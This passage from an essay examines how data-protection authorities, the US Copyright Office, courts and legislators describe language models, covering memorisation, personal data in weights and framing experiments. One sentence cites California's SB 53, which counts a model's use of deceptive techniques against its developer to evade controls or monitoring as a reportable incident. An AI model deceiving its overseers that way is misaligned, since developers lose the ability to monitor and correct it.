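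Neither complaint depends on the weights containing personal data, because even the Hamburg DPA accepts that people can demand corrections to a chatbot's output. But the disagreement over whether the weights contain personal data affects the remedy. The Hamburg paper says the accuracy rule does not apply to the model itself, so on that view an authority could require a correct answer but could hardly order OpenAI to fine-tune the weights.

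### Can a company correct one fact?

The Hamburg paper supports OpenAI's answer to Schrems. It says nobody can adjust particular weights without risking damage to the whole model, and cites the version of Claude that could talk only about the Golden Gate Bridge. This is poor evidence because the researchers distorted that model on purpose and were not trying to correct a fact.

Researchers had edited individual facts in models before either complaint. In 2022 Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues published a method called ROME, which changes the weights in one layer, and used it to make a GPT model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Deleting a fact is harder than changing an answer. In 2023 Vaidehi Patil, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal tried to recover facts that such methods had supposedly deleted from GPT-J, a small open-weight model. They succeeded 38 per cent of the time, by rephrasing the question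 or by finding traces of the fact in the activations. A risk of that size could hardly count as insignificant under the EDPB's test. In 2024 Francis and colleagues still described research on making models forget as at an early stage.

Those experiments concern facts that a model has learned, but a wrong birth date may be a new guess each time, like the three that DeepSeek-V3 made about one person's birthday. If ChatGPT was guessing in the same way, its weights held no particular wrong date to delete. OpenAI could have trained the model to answer "I don't know", or put the correct date into the model's input, much as a search tool does.

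"We cannot correct it" was therefore a defensible description of the weights in 2024, at least if "correct" meant a guaranteed and permanent correction, but it was too pessimistic about the product. It may not have been a valid legal defence. Francis and colleagues quote a report in which the EDPB's ChatGPT taskforce said that companies cannot use "technical impossibility" to justify breaking the GDPR.

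### Rulings and proposals in 2026

Neither the Austrian nor the Norwegian complaint appears to have led to a published decision. In a separate case, Italy's authority fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024 over its management of ChatGPT. The Court of Rome suspended that decision in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes the enforcement record as "One Fine, Zero Survivors". So the Hamburg and EDPB accounts have influenced legal advice more than penalties.

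In November 2025 the European Commission proposed narrowing the definition of personal data, so that data would not necessarily be personal just because it could be used to identify someone. This could have given companies that store models a new argument that the weights are not personal data, even if they do hold information about people. The member states rejected the change, as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Their position, which the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October, keeps the existing definition. It is not yet law, because the European Parliament still has to agree on its own position. Earlier in October, Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, described the Parliament's political groups as far apart.

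The member states also want to make it easier to use personal data for AI. According to noyb's *AI* (2026), their text would automatically treat companies as having a legitimate interest in such use, which noyb calls "digital expropriation". If this became law, developers would have less reason to deny that their models contain personal data, since they could more easily claim a legal basis for using that data. They would still have to handle correction requests, because a legal basis does not remove the duty of accuracy.

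Another part of the Commission's proposal covers especially sensitive data, such as health information. The dentists' association CED (2026) quotes the proposed rule, which requires a company that finds such data in its training set or "in the AI system or AI model" to remove it. If removal would take disproportionate effort, the company must instead keep the data out of the system's outputs. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes the Commission's explanation, which refers to data "memorised in the AI system or AI model" and to cases where removing it would mean re-engineering the model. The Commission thus assumes, contrary to the Hamburg paper, that a model can contain personal data. But it also accepts much of OpenAI's practical point, since a company that cannot reasonably remove the data could comply by filtering outputs.

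## Consultations, hearings, statutes and guidance

Data protection authorities were interpreting existing law. When officials consider a new law or new guidance, they often ask for written evidence first, so companies and campaigners have to put their accounts of language models in writing. The US Copyright Office, which advises Congress, has published an unusually complete record of this process. It opened a consultation on generative AI in August 2023 and received more than 10,000 comments. *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (May 2025) gives the Office's conclusions on training, quotes many of the comments, and accepts or rejects their arguments.

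The notice that opened the consultation, printed in the Federal Register (2023), already contained both sides of the later dispute in its first footnote. The Office wrote that generative AI relies on "learning" statistical patterns, and put the verb in quotation marks. It then quoted a statement from an IBM blog post that models "encode a simplified representation of their training data".

### How AI companies described their models

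Nearly everyone agreed that developers copy works to train a model. News/Media Alliance (2023), which represents newspaper and magazine publishers, collected admissions of this from the technology industry, but one of its quotations is misleading. The Alliance lists the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz among those who confirmed the copying, because the firm wrote that "each of these technologies involves the wholesale copying" of copyrighted works. In Andreessen Horowitz's *Comments of a16z* (2023), "these technologies" are search engines, book search tools and video game emulators. The firm did accept elsewhere that training involves copying, so it still belongs on the list.

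The main dispute was about what remains in the model after training. Copyright protects an author's expression but not facts or ideas, so AI companies had a strong reason to describe the weights as facts. Google told the Copyright Office that "there is no copy of the training data" in a model. OpenAI called the weights "large strings of numbers" that reflect statistical relationships, and attributed the opposite view to a "common and unfortunate misperception". Andreessen Horowitz wrote that models are "not vast warehouses of copyrighted material".

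The investors were right to reject the strong version of claim 4a. Google asserted the strong version of claim 4b, which was already wrong as a general statement because Llama 1 65B, released by Meta earlier that year, had memorised parts of the first Harry Potter book.

Anthropic (2023) wrote that a model consists of parameters "(i.e., unprotectable facts), not the content itself". By calling the parameters unprotectable facts, Anthropic assumed the legal conclusion it needed to prove. A JPEG file also consists of numbers, but together they can make up somebody's photograph.

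To support its account, Anthropic cited its own interpretability study from that month as evidence that general concepts, rather than memorisation, may drive a model's behaviour. The study examined a model with a single layer, so it was weak evidence about Claude. A model can also contain both general concepts and memorised passages. Anthropic conceded that models can memorise parts of their training data in limited circumstances, and said it removed duplicates and filtered outputs to prevent this.

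Others described memorisation as rare. OpenAI called it "a bug, not a feature", and Meta cited a study in which one model had memorised about 1 per cent of its training data. The Office pointed out that this model's training collection held more than 200 million documents, so even 1 per cent might not be trivial. TechNet, an industry group, argued less convincingly that training must extract only unprotected elements, since users cannot easily tell which works a model trained on. But users might be unable to tell simply because the developer has not published a list of those works.

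Several companies also compared training with human learning. Locus' *AI News* (2023) quotes Meta's argument that extracting facts from a work does not infringe copyright, whether it is done by a machine or by a person learning from a book. According to The Decoder's *Meta, Google, OpenAI defend AI's transformative use of copyrighted data*, OpenAI wrote that a model that sees many pictures labelled "cup" learns what makes something a cup much as a human child does.

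Some commenters who made this comparison relied on *Fair Learning*, a 2021 article by Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey. Lemley now argues, with Cooper, that some models probably contain copies of famous books. This is compatible with the article, because copying can be fair use even if the resulting model contains a copy.

The companies tended to make smaller claims about what a model stores than about what it learns. OpenAI described the weights as statistical relationships, but also wrote that pretraining teaches a model the foundations of "language, grammar, and reasoning". Andreessen Horowitz said training extracts facts and statistical patterns, but later in the same submission argued that a model needs varied text to "discern the meanings" of words. It also predicted that AI would soon exceed humans at the most complex mathematical problems, which looks much more plausible after the proofs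 of 2026 than it might have in 2023. These statements are consistent, because a system that learns from statistics may still learn to reason. But a reader who saw only the passages about storage would get a very different idea of what these companies thought they were building.

### How rights holders described the same models

Rights holders mostly used claim 4a. Two record industry groups said that models store representations of recordings, "even if this is in compressed form". Universal Music Group compared generative AI to a device that the developer has "pre-loaded" with copyrighted content. The National Music Publishers' Association called a model an "abstract agglomeration" of its training material and argued that this made the whole model an adaptation of those works.

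Others did not commit to a mechanism. As quoted by the Office, News/Media Alliance argued that when a model produces near-identical text, the effect is the same as retention "regardless of the exact technical processes employed". Universal pointed to a lawsuit in which music publishers listed 500 examples of Anthropic's model reproducing song lyrics on request. These arguments depend only on the weak version of claim 4a. They are stronger than the comparison with a pre-loaded device, which suggests that the model contains every work in its training data.

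The Association of American Publishers used claim 1 instead. It argued that training does not extract an author's ideas, facts or concepts, but "solely extracts the exact expressive choices", meaning the words and their order. This is close to the strong version of the claim, which people usually make to belittle language models. Here it strengthened the case against AI companies, because copyright protects the order of an author's words, and a model that had learned only word sequences would have taken only expression.

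The tracing experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku contradict the word "solely", because some of the model's features worked across languages that share hardly any word sequences. The Authors Guild argued more defensibly that AI companies look for professionally written books for how they express things. That can be true even if models also learn ideas and facts.

### What the Copyright Office accepted

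| Argument | Made by | The Office's view in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A model contains no copy of its training data | Google, OpenAI | Wrong for works that a model has memorised |
| The whole model is an adaptation of the works it trained on | National Music Publishers' Association | Only if it has retained substantial protected expression from the work in question |
| Training is "non-expressive" analysis | Anthropic, Google | Mistaken |
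| Training is like human learning | Meta, OpenAI and others | A faulty analogy |
| Training uses works for a new purpose | Many companies and some academics | Often true, but it depends on what the model is for |

On the weights, the Office largely followed Cooper and Grimmelmann. It agreed with them that the patterns a model learns can be abstract, highly specific or anything in between. One of its examples is Noam Chomsky's sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which is grammatical but makes no sense. After "Colorless", Meta's Llama 3 gave "green" a probability of 20 per cent and each later word more than 90 per cent. Multiplying these shows how often it would finish the sentence:

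0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.15

That is at least one time in seven for words that hardly ever occur together anywhere else, so the pattern the model learned is the sentence itself.

The Office reasoned that if a model can produce a close copy of a work that was not in the prompt, the work "must exist in some form in the model's weights". It found a "strong argument" that anyone who copies those weights also copies the work. The work is fixed because the weights do not change after training, and people can perceive it with the help of a machine because software can display it. Copying the weights does not infringe works that the model has not memorised. The Office therefore accepted the weak versions of both 4a and 4b. Its analysis of the weights does not explain how to treat a passage that a model produces only once in hundreds of attempts, which Lemley and Cooper later identified as the hard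 case.

The Office drew on interpretability research to answer the argument about "non-expressive" use. Anthropic had written that it used works only to analyse statistical relationships between words and concepts, and that this was unrelated to the works' expressive purpose. The Office replied that language models train on very long texts and absorb how authors select and arrange words in sentences, paragraphs and whole documents, which it called "the essence of linguistic expression". In support, a footnote cites a study that Anthropic itself had published six weeks earlier, in which Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku plans its rhymes.

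The footnote supports only a limited point. Haiku's ability to plan a rhyme shows that it learned something about how people write verse. But nobody owns the technique of rhyming, and the experiment did not show that Haiku took a particular poet's words. The Office also had other reasons for its conclusion, including that these models can produce expressive works, so it would very probably have reached the same view without the study.

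The Office rejected the comparison with human learning for two reasons. First, the law does not let a student copy every book in the library in order to learn, so even a perfect analogy would not excuse a company that did so. Second, people keep "only imperfect impressions" of what they read, while training involves perfect copies and produces a model that writes at superhuman speed and scale.

Part of the second reason wrongly compares a person's memory with the developer's training files, which hold the perfect copies. The weights, like a person's memory, retain only imperfect impressions of most books. The second reason's points about speed and scale are sound, and the first reason is sufficient on its own. Within weeks, two federal judges in San Francisco disagreed about the same comparison.

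### How much the technical account mattered

The Office's main conclusion about fair use depends more on what a model is for than on how it works. It thought training a general-purpose model on a large and varied collection would often be "transformative", meaning that it gives the works a new purpose, which favours fair use. The case is strongest for a model used for research or for moderating online content, and weakest for one trained further on pictures from an animated series so that it can draw the characters. Training may also be more transformative if the developer uses filters that effectively prevent the model from reproducing copyrighted text, even though filters do not change the model's weights.

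Only the Office's view of the weights depends directly on a technical account, and that account is accurate. A popular account could have changed this part of the report. If the Office had accepted Google's statement that a model contains no copies, it would have had to conclude that people who download a model never copy the works it was trained on. The Office examined the statement and rejected it.

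The report is not binding. The law firm Manatt, in *Copyright Office Releases Pre-Publication Report on Copyrighted Works in Generative AI Training*, calls its weight unclear but expects it to have some persuasive authority in court. The Copyright Office released it as a "pre-publication version" less than 24 hours before the Office's head, Shira Perlmutter, was dismissed. The Office had not issued a final version by July, according to HHR Art Law's *Sneak Peak Copyright Office Releases Pre-Publication Version of Third Report* (2025).

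### Safety hearings and frontier AI laws

Both kinds of account have also appeared in American political debates about safety. In March 2023 Senator Chris Murphy wrote on Twitter that ChatGPT "decided to teach itself" advanced chemistry, which presents a result of training as the model's own choice. At a Senate hearing that May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, advised senators to think of GPT-4 as "a tool, not a creature". Five months later, his company compared a model's learning with a child's in its submission to the Copyright Office.

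People can describe language models in deflationary terms and still take severe risks seriously. Altman warned at the same hearing that if the technology goes wrong, "it can go quite wrong". *A Guide to AI Interpretability* (2025), written for policymakers by the American advocacy group ARI, describes language models as systems that learn trillions of entangled statistical associations. ARI treats the entanglement as a reason for more oversight, because it makes a model's decisions hard to trace.

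The main state laws on the most powerful models don't address how those models work internally. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act has the same revenue threshold and requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours. A legislator who believed that models only predict words could consistently have voted for either law, since a word predictor connected to other software can still cause an incident.

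SB 53 contains some humanising language. One kind of reportable incident is a model's use of "deceptive techniques" against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. In people, deception usually implies intention, but a regulator could apply the rule by looking at what the model did and whether that made a catastrophe more likely, without deciding whether the model had intentions in a human sense.

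ARI would make the law depend more directly on models' internals. It proposes standard disclosures about how well developers understand their models, and possibly tax credits or preference in government purchasing for models that developers can show they understand. These measures would give companies a reason to invest in interpretability. Officials would also have to judge explanations that are still very incomplete, and ARI itself expects complete understanding of frontier systems to remain unlikely.

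### Declaring that AI is not sentient

Other state measures concern the status of AI. Idaho barred AI from legal personhood in 2022, before ChatGPT existed, in a law that also covers animals and features of the environment. Utah passed a similar ban in 2024. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would go further and declare AI systems "nonsentient", a factual claim that the Idaho and Utah laws do not make.

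The ban on personhood does not depend on the claim that AI is not sentient, because a legislature could refuse personhood even to a sentient system. Corporations are legal persons although they feel nothing, and most animals can suffer but have no legal personality. Declaring in a statute that AI is not sentient does not make it true, and evidence about next-token prediction or a model's internal computations does not settle the question either.

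The practical aim of such bills is usually to keep people and companies responsible for what their systems do. Courts can already hold them responsible without a declaration. In *Moffatt v Air Canada*, which Lin cites, a Canadian tribunal applied ordinary law and held the airline liable for wrong information from its chatbot. It rejected the airline's humanising argument that the chatbot could be responsible separately from the company.

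### Guidance for lawyers and academic authors

A mistaken account of language models can also make a rule too broad. After the fabricated citations in *Mata v Avianca*, American courts began to order lawyers to disclose or certify their use of AI. Lin objects that some of these orders cover AI use in general, when the danger is invented sources. Such an order would apply equally to a lawyer who asked a chatbot for cases and to one who asked it to shorten a paragraph. Lin prefers the approach of NIST, the US standards agency. In its guidance on generative AI, NIST distinguishes between pretrained models, adapted models and deployed systems, and asks organisations to document fine-tuning and retrieval.

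Lin's main case study is academic publishing. Lin applies the taxonomy of misconceptions to AI policies in force on 1 April 2026 at the publisher SAGE and two professional bodies, the Association for Psychological Science (APS) and the American Psychological Association. SAGE and APS both state that generative AI is "unable to replicate human creative and critical thinking". Lin criticises this for treating such thinking as something a system either has completely or lacks. In Lin's view, policy writers should name the task and ask how reliably a particular system performs it.

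This criticism is fair. The sentence is hard to defend if it is about results, since one of Lin's own examples, FunSearch, pairs a language model with an automatic evaluator and has discovered new mathematical constructions. If it means that models don't think by the same process as people, it may well be right, but that gives an editor no reason to restrict them. The rules have better grounds. Models can produce fluent falsehoods, which is the weak version of claim 3, so authors should check citations.

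A second example is less convincing. SAGE warns authors that language models "could inadvertently reproduce significant text chunks" from sources without citing them. Lin thinks this encourages people to picture a model as a lookup table and distracts from more common problems, such as uncredited paraphrase. But SAGE wrote only that models could do this, which is true. Lin's objection is about emphasis, so the example does not show that SAGE misunderstood the technology.

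The analysis covers only three organisations, and Lin alone chose the quotations and decided which misconception each one showed. Another reader might have classified them differently, as the text-chunks example suggests. Lin does not show that any publisher adopted a rule because of a misconception.

Journal policies on AI may make little practical difference in any case. Lin cites a study in which about 70 per cent of journals had adopted AI policies, most of which required authors to disclose their use of AI. Few authors did so, and AI-assisted writing kept increasing. The researchers found no detectable difference in how common it was between journals with and without a policy.

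## Do explanations change decisions? Experiments and comparisons

Freire and colleagues believe that the way people describe AI systems influences "the roles we allow them to occupy in society". Finding a misconception in a policy, as Lin did with the publishers' rules, is not enough to show this, because the writers may have added it to explain a rule they wanted anyway. A description shapes a decision only if the decision-maker would have decided differently without it. Researchers can test this by giving similar people different descriptions of the same thing and comparing their choices, but for real rulings and laws they have to compare documents.

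### Crime as a beast or a virus

In the best-known experiment of this kind, described in *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in a fictional city called Addison. Half read that crime was a "wild beast preying on" the city and half that it was a "virus infecting" it, with identical statistics in both versions. Asked what Addison should do, 74 per cent of the beast group favoured enforcement, such as more police or harsher sentences, compared with 56 per cent of the virus group. The others favoured social reforms such as better schools. Most students said the statistics were the most influential part of the report, and only 3 per cent named the metaphor.

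In a second experiment, changing the word "beast" to "virus" had a similar effect (71 against 54 per cent). But the effect disappeared when people only gave a synonym for one of the two words before reading a report without the metaphor. In two further experiments, with different participants, people chose which aspect of the problem to investigate. The metaphor influenced their choices in the experiment where it opened the report, but not in the one where it came at the end. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that a metaphor works by organising the information that follows. If so, a description of language models on the first page of a legal brief would have more influence than one on the last.

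Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, could not reproduce the effect. To compare each metaphor with a neutral description, they added a group that read that crime was a "problem". In four experiments, with 253, 259, 252 and 1,026 people, the metaphor made no significant difference. They scored people's two preferred measures from 0 (both reform) to 2 (both enforcement). In the largest experiment, the averages were 1.05 for people who read "beast", 1.09 for "virus" and 1.10 for "problem". In the two experiments that also asked for people's views beforehand, reading about crime moved every group towards enforcement.

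Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that people had come to see one of the measures on offer, neighbourhood watch programmes, more as reform than enforcement. On a scale from 0 (reform) to 100 (enforcement), people rated the programmes 59 in 2011 and 37 in 2014. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky counted them as reform and combined Steen and colleagues' largest experiment with a new one of their own, 34.0 per cent of people who read the beast metaphor chose enforcement, against 29.6 per cent of those who read the virus metaphor. The effect reversed under the old classification, so it is not very robust.

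Their next experiment was cleaner because its 521 participants could choose only between police patrols and school reform. In the beast group, 61.0 per cent chose patrols, compared with 53.4 per cent in the virus group. The 7.6-point gap was about a third of the gap between Republicans and Democrats in the same experiment. In 2011 Thibodeau and Boroditsky had described the metaphor's effect as larger than the difference between the parties.

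Brugman, Burgers and Vis (2019), in *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts*, combined 91 experiments with 34,783 participants. They left out the 2011 crime study because it had no neutral description to compare with. They measured effects with Cohen's d:

d = (average with the metaphor − average without it) / standard deviation

The last column of this table converts d into the chance that a random reader of the metaphor leans further in the metaphor's direction than a random reader of the literal version. The conversion assumes that opinions follow a bell curve.

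| What the researchers varied | d | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Metaphorical words, such as "battle" for a debate | 0.04 | 51% |
| The whole way of presenting an issue, such as an election as a contest of strategy | 0.22 | 56% |
| Both kinds combined | 0.11 | 53% |

Even these figures may be slightly too high, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects. The effect on what people intended to do was not statistically significant, and no study measured what they did in politics. Judging by these results, replacing the verb "learns" in a report on AI would change very little. An extended comparison such as Chiang's blurry JPEG might have a somewhat larger effect.

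### Experiments on descriptions of AI

In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024), Inie, Druga and colleagues, including Emily Bender, a co-author of the stochastic parrots paper, tested the common worry that humanising language makes people trust AI too much. They invented 16 products, such as a legal adviser and a shopping assistant, and described each in both humanising and plain language. In the main studies, 954 people chose between pairs of similar products, one described in each way. Overall, they were no more likely to trust the humanised product. In the first of two studies, however, people chose humanised recommendation systems and personal assistants about 57 per cent of the time when these were described as if they could think. Inie and colleagues concluded that the combination of product and wording mattered more than humanising language in general.

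Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, asked about matters closer to policy. In their main experiment, 718 Americans read seven or eight pages about language models or recommendation systems, in either humanising or plain wording. Both versions said that nobody fully understands the models, but the humanising one referred to how they "think and make the decisions they do" and the plain one to "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, they answered questions about who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans could lose control of it, and how well testing can make it safe.

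For 12 of the 13 measures, the combined results favoured no meaningful difference between the wordings. The results for language models alone were less clear. They favoured no difference on seven measures, including the responsibility of developers and the value of safety testing. They were inconclusive on five, including loss of control, and gave weak evidence of an effect on one.

Another 97 people read openly alarming articles about AI. Afterwards they viewed its effect on society more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing, but they blamed developers and users about as much as before. The result for safety testing is less certain because the researchers asked different questions about it before and after the reading. They asked the same question about society both times, and the evidence for that change was very strong. Hou and colleagues suggest that readers respond more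 to the substance of a text than to its style.

The content of the explanation also mattered in an experiment with short videos. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied 470 American adults with no special knowledge of AI. Some watched a video on how a language model generates text, some on what it is useful for, and some on its potential as a companion, while the rest watched nothing. People who saw the companion video rated models as more capable of things like having intentions or remembering, averaging 2.76 on a seven-point scale against 2.40 for everyone else.

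Trust in the models' output was lowest among people who had seen the companion video (4.31) and highest among those who had seen the model presented as a tool (4.77). Judging by the reported margins of error, the gap is about 0.4 standard deviations, well above the average effect of a political metaphor. A campaign against humanising language could therefore change how people picture a chatbot without making them more careful with it.

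Of the materials tested in these experiments, the video about how models generate text came closest to the next-word explanation. It did not lower people's estimates of a model's mental capacities, and those who saw it felt more positive about language models than those who saw no video. In a follow-up study, 604 people answered difficult factual questions with the help of a fictional chatbot, which sometimes contradicted itself. For example, one answer confirmed that people can dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, then added that diving there was completely banned. People who had seen this video were less likely to rely on such answers. This supports the writers who want the public to know how a chatbot produces text, but it doesn't show that the explanation has to deny that a model can reason or know anything.

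Unlike these three studies, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey experiment in seven countries, measured support for regulation. It found more support among people who knew more about AI and among those who considered it a high risk. But the researchers varied the proposed rules, not the description of the technology, so the survey can't show whether a different explanation would have changed people's support.

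None of the experiments on crime or AI was designed to test judges or officials. The participants were students or people recruited online, who read for a few minutes and had nothing at stake. A judge has months, hears experts from both sides and has to give reasons, which should weaken the effect of a slogan. Legal expertise is not complete protection, though. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law*, describe legal scholars who took "pre-training" to mean preparing the data before training begins. The lawyers and computer scientists at the workshop sorted out such misunderstandings by talking to each other, often after several false starts.

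### Removing the account from the document

The closest substitute for an experiment on a real decision is to delete the explanation from the document and check whether the remaining reasons still lead to the same result. This tests the written argument, which may differ from what persuaded its writer. In *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, a 2013 follow-up to the crime study, Thibodeau and Boroditsky found that the metaphor influenced even people who could not remember it. A judge could likewise be influenced by a comparison that never appears in the judgment, or quote one that had no influence. But other courts and companies will apply the written reasons, so it still matters whether those reasons depend on an error.

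| Document | Account of the model | Is the account accurate? | Would the outcome change without it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamburg discussion paper on personal data | The weights hold only relations between tokens | Not for facts the model has learned well | Yes |
| Munich ruling on song lyrics | The model has memorised the songs; how it did so is left open | Yes | Yes, for the claim about the model |
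| US Copyright Office report, on model weights | The weights contain works that the model has memorised | Yes | Yes |
| London ruling on photographs | The model learns statistics and stores no training images | Yes for the works in the case, but too broad as a general rule | No, since Getty had no evidence of memorisation |
| California ruling that let artists' claims proceed | The model holds compressed copies of its training images | Only for some images | Perhaps not, since the artists also cited research on extraction |
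| Frontier AI laws in California and New York | Hardly any | – | No |

The Hamburg paper is the only document in the table whose conclusion clearly depends on an inaccurate account. The authority needed the premise that the weights hold nothing about individuals to conclude that storing a model never involves processing personal data. Without that premise, it might still have reached a narrower conclusion, because it also argued that extracting data takes disproportionate effort. The European board later rejected the paper's general conclusion.

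In Munich and at the Copyright Office, the result also depended on a technical claim, but the claim was correct. The Munich judges left open how the model works. That is probably a good way for a court to protect itself from misleading descriptions, because it can base its decision on what people have gotten a model to output, which both sides can check.

Judges in Munich and London described the technology differently and reached opposite results a week apart, but the evidence, the law and even the type of model also differed, so comparing their rulings can't isolate the effect of the description. The rulings by Alsup and Chhabria are better matched. The two judges disagreed about the comparison with schoolchildren, but both ruled for the AI company.

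### Interests and legal tests

A simpler explanation for the popular accounts in legal documents is that lawyers choose whichever one helps their client. In its comments to the Copyright Office, OpenAI described the weights as statistics when the issue was copying, and compared a model's learning to a child's when it defended training as fair use. Both descriptions can be true, but OpenAI used each where it helped its case. Publishers, on the other side of the dispute, chose a very deflationary account of training because it suited their copyright claims.

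In the Georgia defamation case, Mark Walters and OpenAI drew opposite conclusions from the same description of ChatGPT. Their disagreement came from their interests rather than from different beliefs about the technology.

This explains why an account gets into the record, but doesn't show whether it persuades anyone. A lawyer might repeat a slogan because it persuades judges, but the evidence for that is mixed. The Munich court and the Copyright Office both considered the argument that a model contains no copies and rejected it for memorised works. The London judge accepted a similar description, but it came from the expert evidence and nothing in the case contradicted it.

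The other rival explanation is that most legal questions are not about how a model works. Memorisation decided the claim about the model in Munich, where the court had to determine whether the model reproduced the songs. It did not decide Alsup's ruling on training, which was about fair use. The frontier AI laws apply to developers above certain levels of computing power or revenue, which can be measured without a theory of language models. Lemley and Cooper think that analogies such as storage and compression are too abstract to answer copyright questions, even when they are partly right.

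Legal tests also explain where a wrong account of language models is most dangerous. If a law uses a word such as "copy" or "personal data", a general description of the models can seem to answer the legal question before anyone has looked at a particular one, as happened in Hamburg. But the legal test can't explain everything, because the European board applied the same regulation and reached a different conclusion. The most obvious reason is that it disagreed about what weights can hold, though it was also stricter about how unlikely extraction has to be.

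### Evidence that could settle the question

A better study would start with drafts. California's legislators, for example, dropped a reference to model weights from their law on personal information, but the published versions don't show why. Letters and staff notes from the weeks between those versions might show who asked for the change and what they argued. Courts rarely release their drafts, so researchers would have to interview judges and clerks. They would need to be careful with those interviews, because in the crime experiments, people who chose a policy after reading a metaphor seldom mentioned the metaphor.

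An experiment on judges would avoid this problem. Researchers could give them the same invented copyright case but vary how the expert describes the weights: as "statistical correlations", as "compressed copies", or through a plain report of which passages testers had extracted. Half of the files should include evidence of memorisation, to test whether good evidence cancels out the effect of a misleading description.

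The main obstacle is finding enough judges. To meet a usual standard of reliability, a comparison between two groups needs roughly 16/d² people in each, where d is the effect size. Detecting an effect as large as the difference in trust between the companion and tool videos (0.4) would take about 100 judges per group, which is feasible. Detecting the average effect in the meta-analysis (0.11) would take about 1,300 per group.

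The other possibility is to compare matched cases, and the pending American copyright suits should provide plenty of material. Researchers could record which account of the model each side used before the judge ruled, then compare cases with the same legal question and similar evidence of extraction. At least two people should classify the accounts independently, without knowing who won.
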